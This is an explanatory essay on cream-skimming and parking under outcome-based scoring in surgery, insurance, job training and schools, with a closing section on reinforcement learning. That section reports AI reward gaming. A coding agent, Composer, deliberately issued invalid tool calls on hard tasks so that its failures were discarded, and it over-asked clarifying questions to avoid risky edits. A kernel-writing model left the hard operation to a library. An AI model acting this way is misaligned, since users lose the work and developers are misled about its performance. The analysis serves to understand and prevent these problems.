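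*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' predictions in many kinds of surgery, with 33,657 patients. Surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die, but they consistently overestimated the risk. Statistical tools generally did better, and tools that combined a statistical score with the surgeon's judgement did best.

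If adding the surgeon's judgement to a risk model improves its predictions, the surgeon must know something useful that the model leaves out. Such an improvement is some of the best evidence that hidden risk exists. Surgeons overestimate risk, but even one who puts every patient's risk at twice its true level can still choose the safer of two patients with the same score.

Other findings give less support to the idea that surgeons have private knowledge of risk. The American College of Surgeons quotes a researcher, Dr Brat, whose team found that surgeons' intuition added nothing to a widely used risk calculator. *How Accurate is Cardiac Surgeons' Prediction of Operative Mortality Rate?* (Oo and Chan, 2023) pooled four studies with 6,795 patients. Surgeons predicted a death rate of 6.90% and the models 6.94%, while the actual rate was 4.74%. Compared with the models, surgeons underestimated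 the danger to high-risk patients, which would make them more willing to take the hardest cases. So surgeons probably have some private knowledge, but much less than the ten surgeons in the example.

If a surgeon refuses a patient because she wrongly believes he has a high hidden risk, he loses the operation and her expected score doesn't improve.

### Whether better models would close the gap

The British angioplasty model is good, but it omits an important risk factor, how well the heart pumps. Its developers left this out because hospitals had not recorded it for 50.7% of patients, or for 67.4% of those having emergency or salvage procedures. Adding it would have raised the C statistic only from 0.848 to 0.852. Yet a very weak heart multiplied the odds of death by 2.2 or 5.3, depending on how the researchers handled the missing records. A patient who would have a 2% risk of death with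 a healthy heart would have a risk of about 4% or 10% with a very weak one.

The cardiologist may know which of these patients she is treating. The C statistic barely changes because the other risk factors already largely determine how patients are ranked. A high C statistic is therefore poor evidence that little hidden risk remains.

Machine learning can improve predictions by finding combinations of risk factors that ordinary regression misses. One study in Yang and colleagues' review compared predictions by POTTER, a machine-learning tool for emergency surgery, with those of four surgeons who read descriptions of 150 past cases. POTTER had a C statistic of 0.88, against 0.84 for the surgeons. It predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths, while the surgeons predicted more than twice as many as occurred.

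But the surgeons in that study never met the patients, so they couldn't notice anything the descriptions left out. A better algorithm can't make up for information that nobody recorded. Models that read doctors' notes might capture some details missing from the structured data, such as the poor mobility that worried the veterans' surgeons. In 2017, Shahian and colleagues considered the largely unstructured information in electronic records much less useful than registry data. Software has since become much better at reading free text, which weakens that objection, but doctors would be writing the notes used to calculate their own scores.

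### Small numbers of operations

Even if the model predicted every patient's risk perfectly, a surgeon of average skill could still have a bad year by chance. If her patients have an average risk of 2%, her chance of having at least twice as many deaths as expected depends on how many operations the score covers:

| Operations in the score | Expected deaths | Chance of an O/E of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
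| 50 | 1 | About 26% |
| 100 | 2 | About 14% |
| 300 | 6 | About 2% |

Over a decade, a surgeon who did 100 such operations a year would have about a four-in-five chance of at least one year that bad.

Hard cases can make the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) more stable, provided the model predicts their risk accurately. If a surgeon has 100 patients with a 2% risk of death, the standard deviation of O/E is about 0.70. If ten of them instead have a 20% risk, expected deaths rise from 2 to 3.8 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.48. This helps explain why the simulated nightmare years did so little damage. But the surgeon would also have nearly twice as many deaths on average, and would look worse to anyone who saw only the raw number.

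Individual scores also depend on choices about which patients to count. Hannan's team recalculated New York's angioplasty results under different rules for including patients in shock. Shahian and colleagues report that the results were closely correlated (at least 0.92), but 10% to 15% of the cardiologists who were outliers under one rule were not outliers under another.

Hospitals have more patients than individual surgeons do, but chance affects them too. According to *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of a Medicare ranking between two overlapping periods, even though the risk model had not changed. Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine's *Hospital PCI-Related Death Rates Don't Predict Future Performance* (2019) describes a study of angioplasty by Alexander Sandhu and colleagues, in which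 hospitals with a high ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) one year tended to improve the next, and those with a low ratio tended to get worse. The correlation between a hospital's ratio and its later change was −0.65.

A hospital that refuses hard cases after a bad year will probably see its score recover, even if the refusals made no difference. Its doctors might then wrongly conclude that hard cases had caused the low score.

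### Changing the records behind the adjustment

Upcoding can also undermine risk adjustment. Shahian and colleagues report that Green and Wintfeld found large rises in the risk factors that New York's hospitals recorded in the first years of its bypass report cards:

| Share of bypass patients with the risk factor recorded | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
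| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weakly pumping heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Patients' health could hardly have changed this much in two years. Green and Wintfeld suspected that some hospitals were upcoding. Chassin and colleagues replied that the state had changed the definitions of several risk factors and had corrected some underrecording in 1989, after which the figures stabilized. Their audits of medical records support that explanation for the state as a whole. But Hannan and colleagues later found cases of inflated risk factors, and found that some hospitals had left out patients who died, which improves a score more directly.

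Widespread upcoding can hurt honest surgeons because the state refits its model to the new records. Suppose only the original 0.4% of patients really had kidney failure and 20% of them died, while the additional 2.4% were ordinary patients with a 3% death rate. The death rate for all patients recorded with kidney failure would then be (0.4 × 20% + 2.4 × 3%) ÷ 2.8, or about 5.4%. A surgeon who accepted a patient with real kidney failure would get an allowance of roughly 5% for a 20% risk, so most of that risk would go unadjusted.

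Differences in record-keeping can distort a risk-adjustment model even when nobody is cheating. In Medicare's models for heart-attack deaths, a recorded diagnosis of atherosclerosis, the build-up that narrows arteries, lowers the predicted odds of death by about 40%. The disease does not protect patients, but hospitals that examine arteries more often are more likely to record it. The adjustment may therefore make hospitals that perform angioplasty look worse than they are.

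Audits catch some of these problems. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which runs the main American heart-surgery registry, audits 10% of participating hospitals each year and finds 96% to 97% of the data accurate, according to Shahian and colleagues. But that is an average over all fields, and the few that affect predicted risk most may be less accurate. In Massachusetts, for example, reviewers downgraded 30% of the angioplasty cases that hospitals had recorded as shock.

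In 2012, the society's registry also included about 98% of the operations it should have, judging by Medicare claims. The death rate was around 2%, so even the missing 2% could matter if hospitals mainly left out patients who died.

The rule for which deaths count can prevent another kind of manipulation. HCAI (2025), California's health-data department, counts bypass patients who die within 30 days of surgery, even if they have gone home, and those who die within 90 days after a transfer to another hospital. So a hospital can't improve its score by discharging dying patients early.

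### Medicare Advantage: better adjustment and different selection

Medicare Advantage offers a test of what happens when a government improves its risk adjustment. Under this program, the American government pays private health insurers a fixed amount for each older person they cover. Insurers keep what they don't spend, so they gain by attracting people who cost less than the payment formula predicts. They can't reject expensive applicants, but they can shape their advertising, benefits and networks of doctors to appeal to cheaper ones.

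Until 2004, the government's payments to private plans depended mainly on characteristics such as age and sex. The government then phased in a formula that also used people's diagnoses. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan, Kuziemko and Woolston, 2014) found that the plans then began to attract people who were sicker according to the formula, but who cost less than others with the same risk score. The plans were selecting less on the characteristics the formula measured and more on those it left out. The paper estimated that the government's overpayments increased as a result.

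A more accurate formula can cost more than the one it replaces. Suppose the old formula paid $10,000 for any 75-year-old, so an insurer made $4,000 on a healthy member who cost $6,000. The new formula pays $6,000 for healthy people and $20,000 for people with heart failure, which matches the average cost of each group. But half the people with heart failure have mild cases that cost $12,000, and half have severe cases that cost $28,000. An insurer that attracts the mild cases now makes $8,000 on each, twice what it used to make on a healthy member.

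Joseph Newhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2012, arguing that the new formula, together with tighter limits on when members could leave their plans, had greatly reduced selection. The two studies agree that insurers had less reason to avoid people with recorded illnesses, but differ on how much selection remained among people with the same score.

The new formula also rewarded insurers for recording more diagnoses. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in *Upcoding* (2020) that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Not all of the difference is exaggeration, because doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every condition.

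In March 2025, MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that the government would spend $84 billion more that year, or about 20%, on people in private plans than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. It attributed roughly half of the excess to selection and half to more intensive coding. Insurers dispute its methods. The government already reduces every plan's risk scores by the same percentage to offset extra coding, so an insurer that records diagnoses sparingly ends up worse off than one that records as many as it can.

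## Job training, welfare-to-work and school accountability

Outside medicine, the people who choose cases have sometimes ignored the incentive to take easy ones. One of the best-studied examples is a training programme for disadvantaged Americans that Congress created with the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. More than 600 local centres offered classes in job skills, help looking for work, and subsidised training in private firms.

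*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes how the centres earned rewards. The federal government set targets for the share of trainees in work when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and for the wages of those who had jobs. It also gave the states a regression model for adjusting these targets to the local economy and the kind of people each centre trained, which is a form of risk adjustment. A centre that did well could add as much as 20% to 30% to its normal budget. It could spend the money on future trainees but not on staff bonuses.

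### Finding work, and finding it because of the training

Some trainees would have found work anyway. Heckman and colleagues write Y¹ for what a person earns after training and Y⁰ for what the same person would have earned without it. The effect of the training is the difference:

Δ = Y¹ − Y⁰

The JTPA targets depended on Y¹, so a centre could meet them by accepting people with a high Y⁰, who would succeed with or without its help. In this invented example, the applicants who make a centre look best are the ones it helps least:

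| Applicants | In work without training | In work after training | Extra people in work per 100 trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job last month | 80% | 85% | 5 |
| Out of work for three years | 20% | 45% | 25 |

A centre that trains 100 people who have just lost a job reports 85 successes, while one that trains 100 long-term unemployed people reports only 45 but has done five times as much good.

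Risk adjustment removes the unfairness between these centres. If the model correctly predicts that 85% of one group and 45% of the other will find work, both centres just meet their targets. But the model compares trainees with similar trainees elsewhere, not with similar people who had no training, so an average centre would meet its target even if training were useless everywhere. Surgeons' scores have the same limitation, because they don't measure how patients would have fared without the operation.

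Cream-skimming would be the best use of a training centre's money if the strongest applicants also gained most from training. Finding out whether they do takes a control group and years of follow-up. Heckman and colleagues point out that this is why governments reward outcomes rather than gains. Outcome records are cheap to collect, and managers get them in time to act on them.

### How well the targets tracked the benefit

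In the late 1980s, 16 of the centres took part in the National JTPA Study. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could receive training or a control group that could not for the next 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings measures the average effect of the training. It can't show the effect on any one person, because nobody was in both groups. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted people into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and marital status, estimated the effect in each, and checked whether the subgroups with the best short-term results had also gained most.

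The short-term measures explained little of the variation in gains between groups. None explained more than 13%, and most explained less than 5%. For some measures, better scores went with smaller gains. Among women, groups whose average wage on leaving was $1 an hour higher gained about $578 less from the training over 18 months, a result just short of statistical significance. The most encouraging result was for men, whose groups tended to gain more over 30 months if more of their members were in work 13 weeks after leaving, but this also fell just short of significance.

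One possible reason is that good training leads some people to keep studying, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, compared their results with six other studies of training programmes. Four reached much the same conclusion and two were more mixed. In the study most favourable to short-term measures, short-term results did track the benefit, but that programme trained welfare recipients only for home health care, so probably few of them went on to further training.

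Heckman and colleagues also estimated how much the centres' choice of trainees affected the benefit of training. They assumed that those who would earn most without training would also earn most with it, and compared people of the same earnings rank in the trained and control groups. Women from the 20th to the 90th percentile gained about $800 over 18 months. Women below the 20th percentile earned nothing in that time with or without training. Choosing stronger candidates from between the 20th and 90th percentiles would therefore have changed the total benefit very little, while training only the weakest would have reduced it.

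From this they concluded in 2002 that cream-skimming reduced efficiency only slightly and that any objection to it must rest on fairness. Their own figures make this less certain. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained an estimated $3,624 and other women lost $947, a statistically significant difference. Women on welfare also tended to earn less, so a centre protecting its performance figures would have had reason to avoid the people who gained most. But this was one of five significant differences in 32 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two. In 2011 the same researchers wrote more cautiously that "the data do not make a loud statement in either direction".

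### Caseworkers who preferred the hardest cases

In Tennessee in 1987, 70.7% of trainees found work. Anderson and colleagues, in a study described by Heckman and colleagues, estimated that the figure would have been 61.6% if the training centres had chosen eligible people at random. But many eligible people had steady low-paid jobs and no wish for training, and others had never heard of the programme, so the gap doesn't only reflect cream-skimming by the centres.

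Heckman and Smith examined those choices more directly by following people through each stage from eligibility to enrolment, using data from four centres. People with little schooling often never applied because they did not know the programme existed. But among applicants whom a centre had accepted, black people, people without a high-school education, people from poorer families and people without recent work were less likely to enrol. Staff had most influence at this stage, so cream-skimming is a reasonable explanation, although some applicants may have changed their minds.

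Caseworkers at a job training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, preferred the applicants who were least likely to find work, according to *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996) by Heckman, Smith and Taber. The paper used records of everyone who applied to the centre over two years, about a third of whom reached the training experiment. There was only weak evidence that caseworkers chose the people who would gain most from training. They seem to have wanted to help those in greatest need, even though this lowered the centre's expected results.

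This is strong evidence against the idea that a reward for outcomes must lead to cream-skimming, but it does not show that the reward had no effect. Heckman, Smith and Taber suggest that without the reward, caseworkers might have favoured the least employable even more. The evidence also comes from one centre out of more than 600. In Cook County, Illinois, Heinrich found that the local centre wrote targets into its contracts with training providers and set them higher than its own. Caseworkers there knew the targets well and put great weight on placing many people cheaply.

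When the Workforce Investment Act replaced JTPA, the government kept the targets but dropped the regression model that had adjusted them. In 2002, after surveying all 50 states, the US General Accounting Office reported that many officials thought the need to meet targets might be the main factor in deciding who got help. These were impressions, but the US Department of Labor reported the same year that a brief survey of states by its Chicago office had found registrations at only half the level of JTPA enrolment. The department thought start-up problems might explain some of the fall, but it also saw signs that local areas were reluctant to register people who might not meet the targets. The totals don't show whom the centres left out, but one would expect centres to avoid harder cases after losing an adjustment that had given them some credit for taking such cases.

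### Dutch contracts that paid only for results

The Netherlands tied providers' pay much more closely to job placement. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied about 244,000 unemployed and disabled people whom the Dutch benefits agency assigned to private job-placement firms between 2002 and 2005. At first a typical contract paid about half the fee in advance and half when a client found work. By 2005 more than half of the contracts paid nothing unless the client found work.

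The agency tried to prevent cream-skimming by assigning clients in groups. When a firm bid for a contract, it knew the type of client and roughly how many to expect, but not which individuals. It could send back clients it considered unsuitable, but a firm that sent back many risked losing future contracts. On average, firms sent back only 2.2% of clients. Another 13.6% never started, perhaps often because they had already found a job.

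Koning and Heinrich compared the types of client that moved to payment by results with those that did not, before and after the change.

| Estimated effect of paying only for results, in percentage points | Unemployed clients | Disabled clients |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sent the client back | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Client never started, but the firm had not sent them back | −0.1 | +5.5 |
| Client found a job | +2.8 | +1.2 |
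| Job contract of 6 to 12 months | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Job contract of more than 12 months | +0.5 | −2.1 |

The new contracts worked fairly well for unemployed people. More found jobs, though mostly short ones, and there was no sign of extra selection. For disabled people, firms returned more clients and many more clients never started. The share who found work rose slightly, but chance could explain the rise. Koning and Heinrich suggest that some firms may have quietly discouraged clients from starting, which the records would show as the client's own decision.

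Selection also rose in groups of fewer than 50 clients, where luck matters more. If each client has a 34% chance of finding work, a firm with 20 clients has about a 14% chance of placing four or fewer, whereas a firm with 100 clients has well under a 1% chance of placing 20 or fewer. A firm paid only for placements is therefore most at risk from a few hard cases when it has few other clients to offset them, as is a surgeon who does few operations.

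A firm can also accept a client and then do almost nothing for them, which researchers call parking. The Dutch records do not include how much help each client got, so Koning and Heinrich looked for indirect evidence. If firms concentrated on the easier clients, those who found jobs should have found them sooner. Among disabled clients, payment by results shortened the time to a job by nearly a fifth. This is consistent with parking, especially since the total number who found work hardly changed, but the firms may instead have worked faster. The time to a job did not shorten in this way among unemployed clients.

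Firms that returned more clients had lower placement rates, the opposite of what successful cream-skimming would produce. The link disappeared when Koning and Heinrich compared each firm only with itself, so weaker firms probably returned more clients. The study provides little evidence about the hardest cases, because the agency's caseworkers had judged that nearly all the disabled clients on the new contracts had good prospects.

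### Higher prices for harder clients in Britain

Britain's Work Programme for the long-term unemployed did not let firms send clients back, so "creaming" meant concentrating on the easiest of the clients a firm already had. According to the Institute for Employment Studies' *The Work Programme*, firms received a small fee when a client joined, a larger payment once the client had been in work for 13 to 26 weeks, and further payments if the client stayed in work. To discourage creaming and parking, the government paid more for clients from harder-to-help groups.

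Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, examined whether this design removed the incentive. There were nine payment groups, and they explain that a client's group depended on the type of benefit the client had been receiving. That is a crude measure of difficulty, because two people on the same benefit can differ greatly in health, education and work experience, and a firm that has interviewed them will know this.

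The higher prices don't seem to have worked as the government had hoped. Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2013), in *Support for all in the UK Work Programme?*, combined statistics with interviews and concluded that creaming and parking were widespread. They blamed tight budgets, very ambitious targets, payment groups that mixed easy and hard clients, and badly set prices. They could not observe the same programme with a single price for everyone, so the higher prices may still have done some good.

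Paying a higher price for a whole group may fail. Suppose, for example, that a payment group contains easy and hard clients, and £1,000 of help raises an easy client's chance of lasting work by 20 percentage points but a hard client's by only 5.

| Price per lasting job | Expected extra income from helping an easy client | Expected extra income from helping a hard client |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | £1,200 | £300 |
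| £12,000 | £2,400 | £600 |
| £24,000 | £4,800 | £1,200 |

If the government pays £6,000 for each client who finds work, a profit-seeking firm helps the easy clients and neglects the hard ones. Doubling the price doesn't change that, although the government pays twice as much for every easy client who finds work. The firm profits from helping a hard client only if the price exceeds £20,000. Setting separate prices for easy and hard clients would cost much less, if the government could tell them apart.

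Koning and Heinrich point out that parking may save money if the parked clients would have gained little from help, so it is also not obvious that the government should pay whatever is needed to prevent it. The objection to parking would then be that people who need a public service are not getting it.

### Attention near the pass mark

Ordinary public schools usually have to take the children who live nearby, but teachers can still choose which pupils to focus on. Many American states have judged schools by the share of pupils who reach a set standard in tests. Extra teaching for a pupil who is certain to pass, or certain to fail, doesn't change that share.

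Koning and Heinrich describe two studies of how schools responded. Figlio and Rouse (2006) found that Florida schools under pressure to get more pupils above a minimum level concentrated on lower-scoring pupils and on the subjects and year groups tested. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), however, found that Chicago schools neglected pupils far above the standard and also those far below it, who missed out as parked clients do.

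Judging schools by their pass rate rather than their average score gives them less reason to help pupils far below the pass mark. If a pupil's score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100, the school's average improves, but with a pass mark of 50 its pass rate stays the same. JTPA centres also faced thresholds, and Courty and Marschke found that they responded by changing when trainees counted towards their results. Centres kept their least successful trainees enrolled in bad years and let more of them leave in good years, when they were sure of reaching the target even with the failures counted.

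Schools can also raise their pass rates by changing who takes the test. If 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and the rules let it exempt ten of the other 40, its pass rate rises from 60% to 67% without any pupil learning more. Surgeons raise their success rates in the same way when they refuse risky patients. The remedy, as with surgeons, is to count everyone, including the pupils on the roll who did not take the test.

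*Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, the closing chapter of a 2011 book on JTPA, warns that staff get better at exploiting a measure as they learn its weaknesses. A study of a scheme's first few years may therefore find less gaming than occurs later.

### Four conditions that make selection more or less likely

Selection clearly happens outside medicine too. Its strength and form seem to depend on how much providers control their intake, how much they know about a case beyond what the scoring rule accounts for, how much they stand to lose, and how committed they are to the hardest cases.

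| | Control over intake | Private knowledge of difficulty | Stakes | Commitment to the hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgeons | High, as most operations are planned | Some, from examining the patient | Named in public | Varies between surgeons |
| JTPA centres | Moderate, among those who apply | Some about who will find work, little about who will gain | Up to 20–30% of the budget, no staff bonuses | Strong in Corpus Christi, apparently weaker in Cook County |
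| Dutch firms | Low, with a few returns | Little at first, more after meeting clients | Up to the whole fee | Not measured |
| Work Programme firms | None | More than the payment groups capture | Nearly the whole fee | Not measured |
| Schools | Usually low | High, from daily teaching | Public pressure over results | Not measured |

Providers who lose control over intake still have an incentive to avoid hard cases. They can no longer refuse these clients, but they can still park them, which means enrolling them and giving them little help. Parking is harder to detect than refusal because the client is still recorded as receiving a service. Removing control over intake does have one advantage, which is that a parked client who stays unemployed counts as a failure, whereas a patient whom a surgeon refuses never enters her figures. This gives the provider some reason to help, if help would improve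 the client's chances enough.

Heckman and colleagues cite research showing that caseworkers are poor at predicting who will gain from training, though they can use information such as recent work to guess who will find a job. They can therefore select for a good outcome much more easily than for a large benefit. Well-meaning staff who ignore the score and try to help those who would gain most may often choose the wrong people.

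The best evidence on how stakes affect selection comes from the Dutch contracts, because the Netherlands moved some types of client to full payment by results while others stayed on the old terms. Selection rose for disabled clients and small groups, where a firm ran the greatest risk of doing the work and not getting paid, but not for unemployed clients. Large stakes seem to increase selection most when a provider can't spread the risk.

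Commitment is the hardest condition to assess. The Corpus Christi caseworkers evidently cared about the neediest applicants, but they lost nothing personally when results were poor, because the reward went to the centre's budget. Surgeons also have a professional duty to very ill patients, but many in New York said that public reporting had led them to refuse such a patient. Nobody has tested how caseworkers like those in Corpus Christi would choose applicants if their own pay or reputation depended on the results.

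## When training on outcomes rewards an AI for choosing its cases

An AI system has no pay or reputation to protect, but its training can still reward it for avoiding hard cases. Developers who train a system on outcomes usually use reinforcement learning, which works in a loop:

1. The system meets a case and produces a response. Its responses are partly random, so it tries different things in similar cases.
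2. A person or a program gives the result a number, called the reward.
3. The training software adjusts the system's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Responses that earned a high reward become more likely in similar cases, and responses that earned a low one become less likely.
4. The loop starts again with new cases.

Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, learns this way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that a suggestion earns a positive reward if the programmer accepts it and a negative one if not. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

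A high reward has the same effect in this training loop whether the system earned it by doing good work or by avoiding a hard case.

### When there is nothing to choose

Suppose a developer trains a system on a fixed list of 1,000 maths problems, with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Hard problems lower the average reward, but the system can raise it only by solving more of them. No response changes which problem comes next or removes a failure from the total, so the system has no incentive to choose its problems.

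A system may still avoid the hard part of a case that it has to attempt. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write fast programs for graphics chips. In some tasks it was supposed to merge several operations into one, but it merged only the simple ones and left the one worth speeding up, such as a convolution, to a standard software library. This is similar to parking in job-placement schemes. The developers stopped it by giving no reward to any answer that used the library's functions.

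### How a system can avoid hard cases

The incentive can appear once the system's behaviour affects which cases count. A system might decline a case, hand it to a person or another system, discourage a user from pursuing a request, or affect which users come back.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how two kinds of avoidance arose in Composer, a coding agent that Cursor trains on the reactions of real users. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as bad results.

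The other kind was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

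This is good evidence that outcome training can make a commercial product avoid difficult work, but it is the company's own account and doesn't include the number of tasks affected. Jackson and colleagues also write as if Composer had worked out a plan, though training could produce this behavior without one. If Composer sometimes broke a tool call by accident on a hard task, and this earned more reward on average than trying the task and failing, training would make the accident more common.

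### Who gains when the system takes only easy cases

In an invented example, a support system receives 100 cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. It has a 0.9 chance of solving each easy case and a 0.4 chance of solving each hard one. Any case it declines goes to a fallback, meaning the person or system that handles it next.

| | System attempts all 100 | System attempts only the 60 easy cases |
|---|---|---|
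| Cases the system solves | 54 + 16 = 70 | 54 |
| System's success rate | 70% | 90% |
| Total solved if nobody takes the declined cases | 70 | 54 |
| Total solved if the fallback solves 30% of them | 70 | 54 + 12 = 66 |
| Total solved if the fallback solves 60% of them | 70 | 54 + 24 = 78 |

The system's success rate rises from 70% to 90% whatever happens to the other 40 people. They are better off only if the fallback solves more than 40% of their cases, the share the system would have solved. The example assumes that a failed attempt is final and that the fallback has time for the extra work.

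Whether training rewards the system for declining cases depends on how the developer scores outcomes. If each success earns one point, and failures and declined cases earn nothing, attempting all the cases earns 70 points and attempting only the easy ones earns 54, so declining lowers the score. If the developer rewards only the success rate among attempted cases, declining the hard ones raises the reward substantially, and the system would do best by attempting only the safest cases it could find.

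### The chance of success at which an attempt pays

Many scoring rules also take points away for failure. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs *c* and declining earns 0. If the system's chance of success is *p*, an attempt earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Attempting pays when this is more than 0, the reward for declining. Rearranging gives p + pc > c, and so:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

| Cost of a failure (c) | Attempt pays above this chance of success | Best response to a hard case (0.4) |
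|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Attempt |
| 1/3 | 25% | Attempt |
| 2/3 | 40% | No difference |
| 1 | 50% | Decline |
| 3 | 75% | Decline |
| 9 | 90% | Decline |

Cursor chose a threshold like this on purpose. In Jain's simplified version of the reward for Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Dividing all three by 0.75 gives a *c* of 1/3, so a suggestion is worth showing if the chance that the programmer will accept it is above 25%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to question-answering, but starts with a threshold *t* and sets the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t).

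The version of Tab that Cursor trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have dropped mostly suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Withholding a suggestion did little harm, because the programmer could just keep typing.

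A penalty does more harm when the fallback is poor. With a *c* of 1, the support system scores highest by declining all 40 hard cases. If the fallback solves only 30% of those, four fewer people get help than if the system had attempted everything. The developer could have avoided this by setting *c* below 2/3, but would have needed to know roughly how well both the system and the fallback handle hard cases.

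The system must also be able to tell hard cases from easy ones. If it couldn't, it would estimate a 70% chance of success for every case, so it would attempt all of them with a *c* of 1 and decline all of them with a *c* of 3. Jain assumes that Tab has developed some internal estimate of whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, though it isn't directly trained to produce one.

### Why a baseline is not risk adjustment

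Developers often subtract a baseline from each reward before they adjust the weights. A common baseline is the average reward they expect in that kind of case. A success in a hard case then counts for more than a success in an easy one, which looks a lot like the risk adjustment of surgeons' scores. However, subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the incentive to decline hard cases.

Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, give a short proof. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the system gives response *a* in case *s*, let *b*(s) be the baseline for that case, and let ∇ stand for how a quantity changes as the weights change. The baseline's average contribution to the adjustment is:

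b(s) × ∇[sum of π(a|s) over all responses] = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

A baseline can make training less erratic, because a single lucky or unlucky result moves the weights less. It doesn't change the average direction of training, because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1.

Risk adjustment works differently because it applies only to accepted cases. A surgeon gets an allowance for expected deaths only when she operates. The table compares the two methods for a hard case that appears to have a 0.4 chance of success, with *c* = 1. An unadjusted attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. The baseline is −0.1, the average the system would earn if it attempted half of such cases.

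| | Attempt | Decline | Advantage of attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Baseline subtracted from both | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Predicted reward (−0.2) subtracted from attempts only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if the true chance is 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| The same, if the true chance is 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Risk adjustment still leaves an incentive to select on hidden risk by declining cases that are harder than they look, as it does under the p/q rule for surgeons. In the simplest version, with no penalty for failure, the developer subtracts the predicted chance of success *q* from the reward for each attempt. An attempt then earns *p* − *q* on average.

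Suppose 20 of the 40 hard cases really have a 0.2 chance of being solved and the other 20 a 0.6 chance, but all 40 have a predicted chance of 0.4. If the system declines the first 20, it solves 66 cases against a prediction of 62 and looks better than average. If it attempts every case, it solves 70 against a prediction of 70.

The predictions can also drift if the developer keeps updating them from the cases that the system attempts. For example, three equal groups of cases might look the same to the developer but have true chances of success of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first prediction is 0.4 for every case, so the system gains by dropping the 0.2 group. The remaining cases average 0.5, so after the next update the system gains by dropping the 0.4 group too, which leaves only the easiest group. This is an inference from the arithmetic. A developer could prevent the drift by regularly making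 the system attempt a random sample of cases.

Throwing declined cases out of the training data can have a similar effect. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the developer subtracts the average success rate of 0.7 from the score of every attempt. Attempting a hard case with a 0.4 chance of success then earns 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 on average, so the AI becomes less likely to attempt hard cases and more likely to decline them, even though declining has never earned anything. If the developer had kept the declined cases, scored them 0 and subtracted the same 0.7, declining would have earned −0.7 and attempting would have been the better choice. Composer's broken tool calls fit this pattern, because discarded examples could not count against Composer the way failures could.

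Specialists can miss mistakes of this kind. Thomas and Brunskill warn that a baseline that varies with the response can bias training, and they show how to correct for it. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later examined the code behind several papers that had reported good results with such baselines, and found that small programming decisions had introduced an unintended bias.

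### Avoiding the sickest patients on paper

A system that learns only from old records can also raise its score by avoiding cases. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) studied systems that learn how to treat patients from records of what doctors did. Researchers can't go back and try a new treatment plan on those patients, so they estimate how well it would have worked by giving most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends.

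This method can overrate a plan that recommends something no doctor tried on the sickest patients, because those patients get no weight and the estimate becomes an average over healthier people. Liu and colleagues give an example in which half the patients can gain 1 point with the right treatment, while the others lose at least 1 point and can lose 5, so the best possible average is 0. A plan that recommends untried treatments for everyone whose recorded result wasn't positive gets an estimated average of 1, but under that plan the sicker half may actually lose 5 points each.

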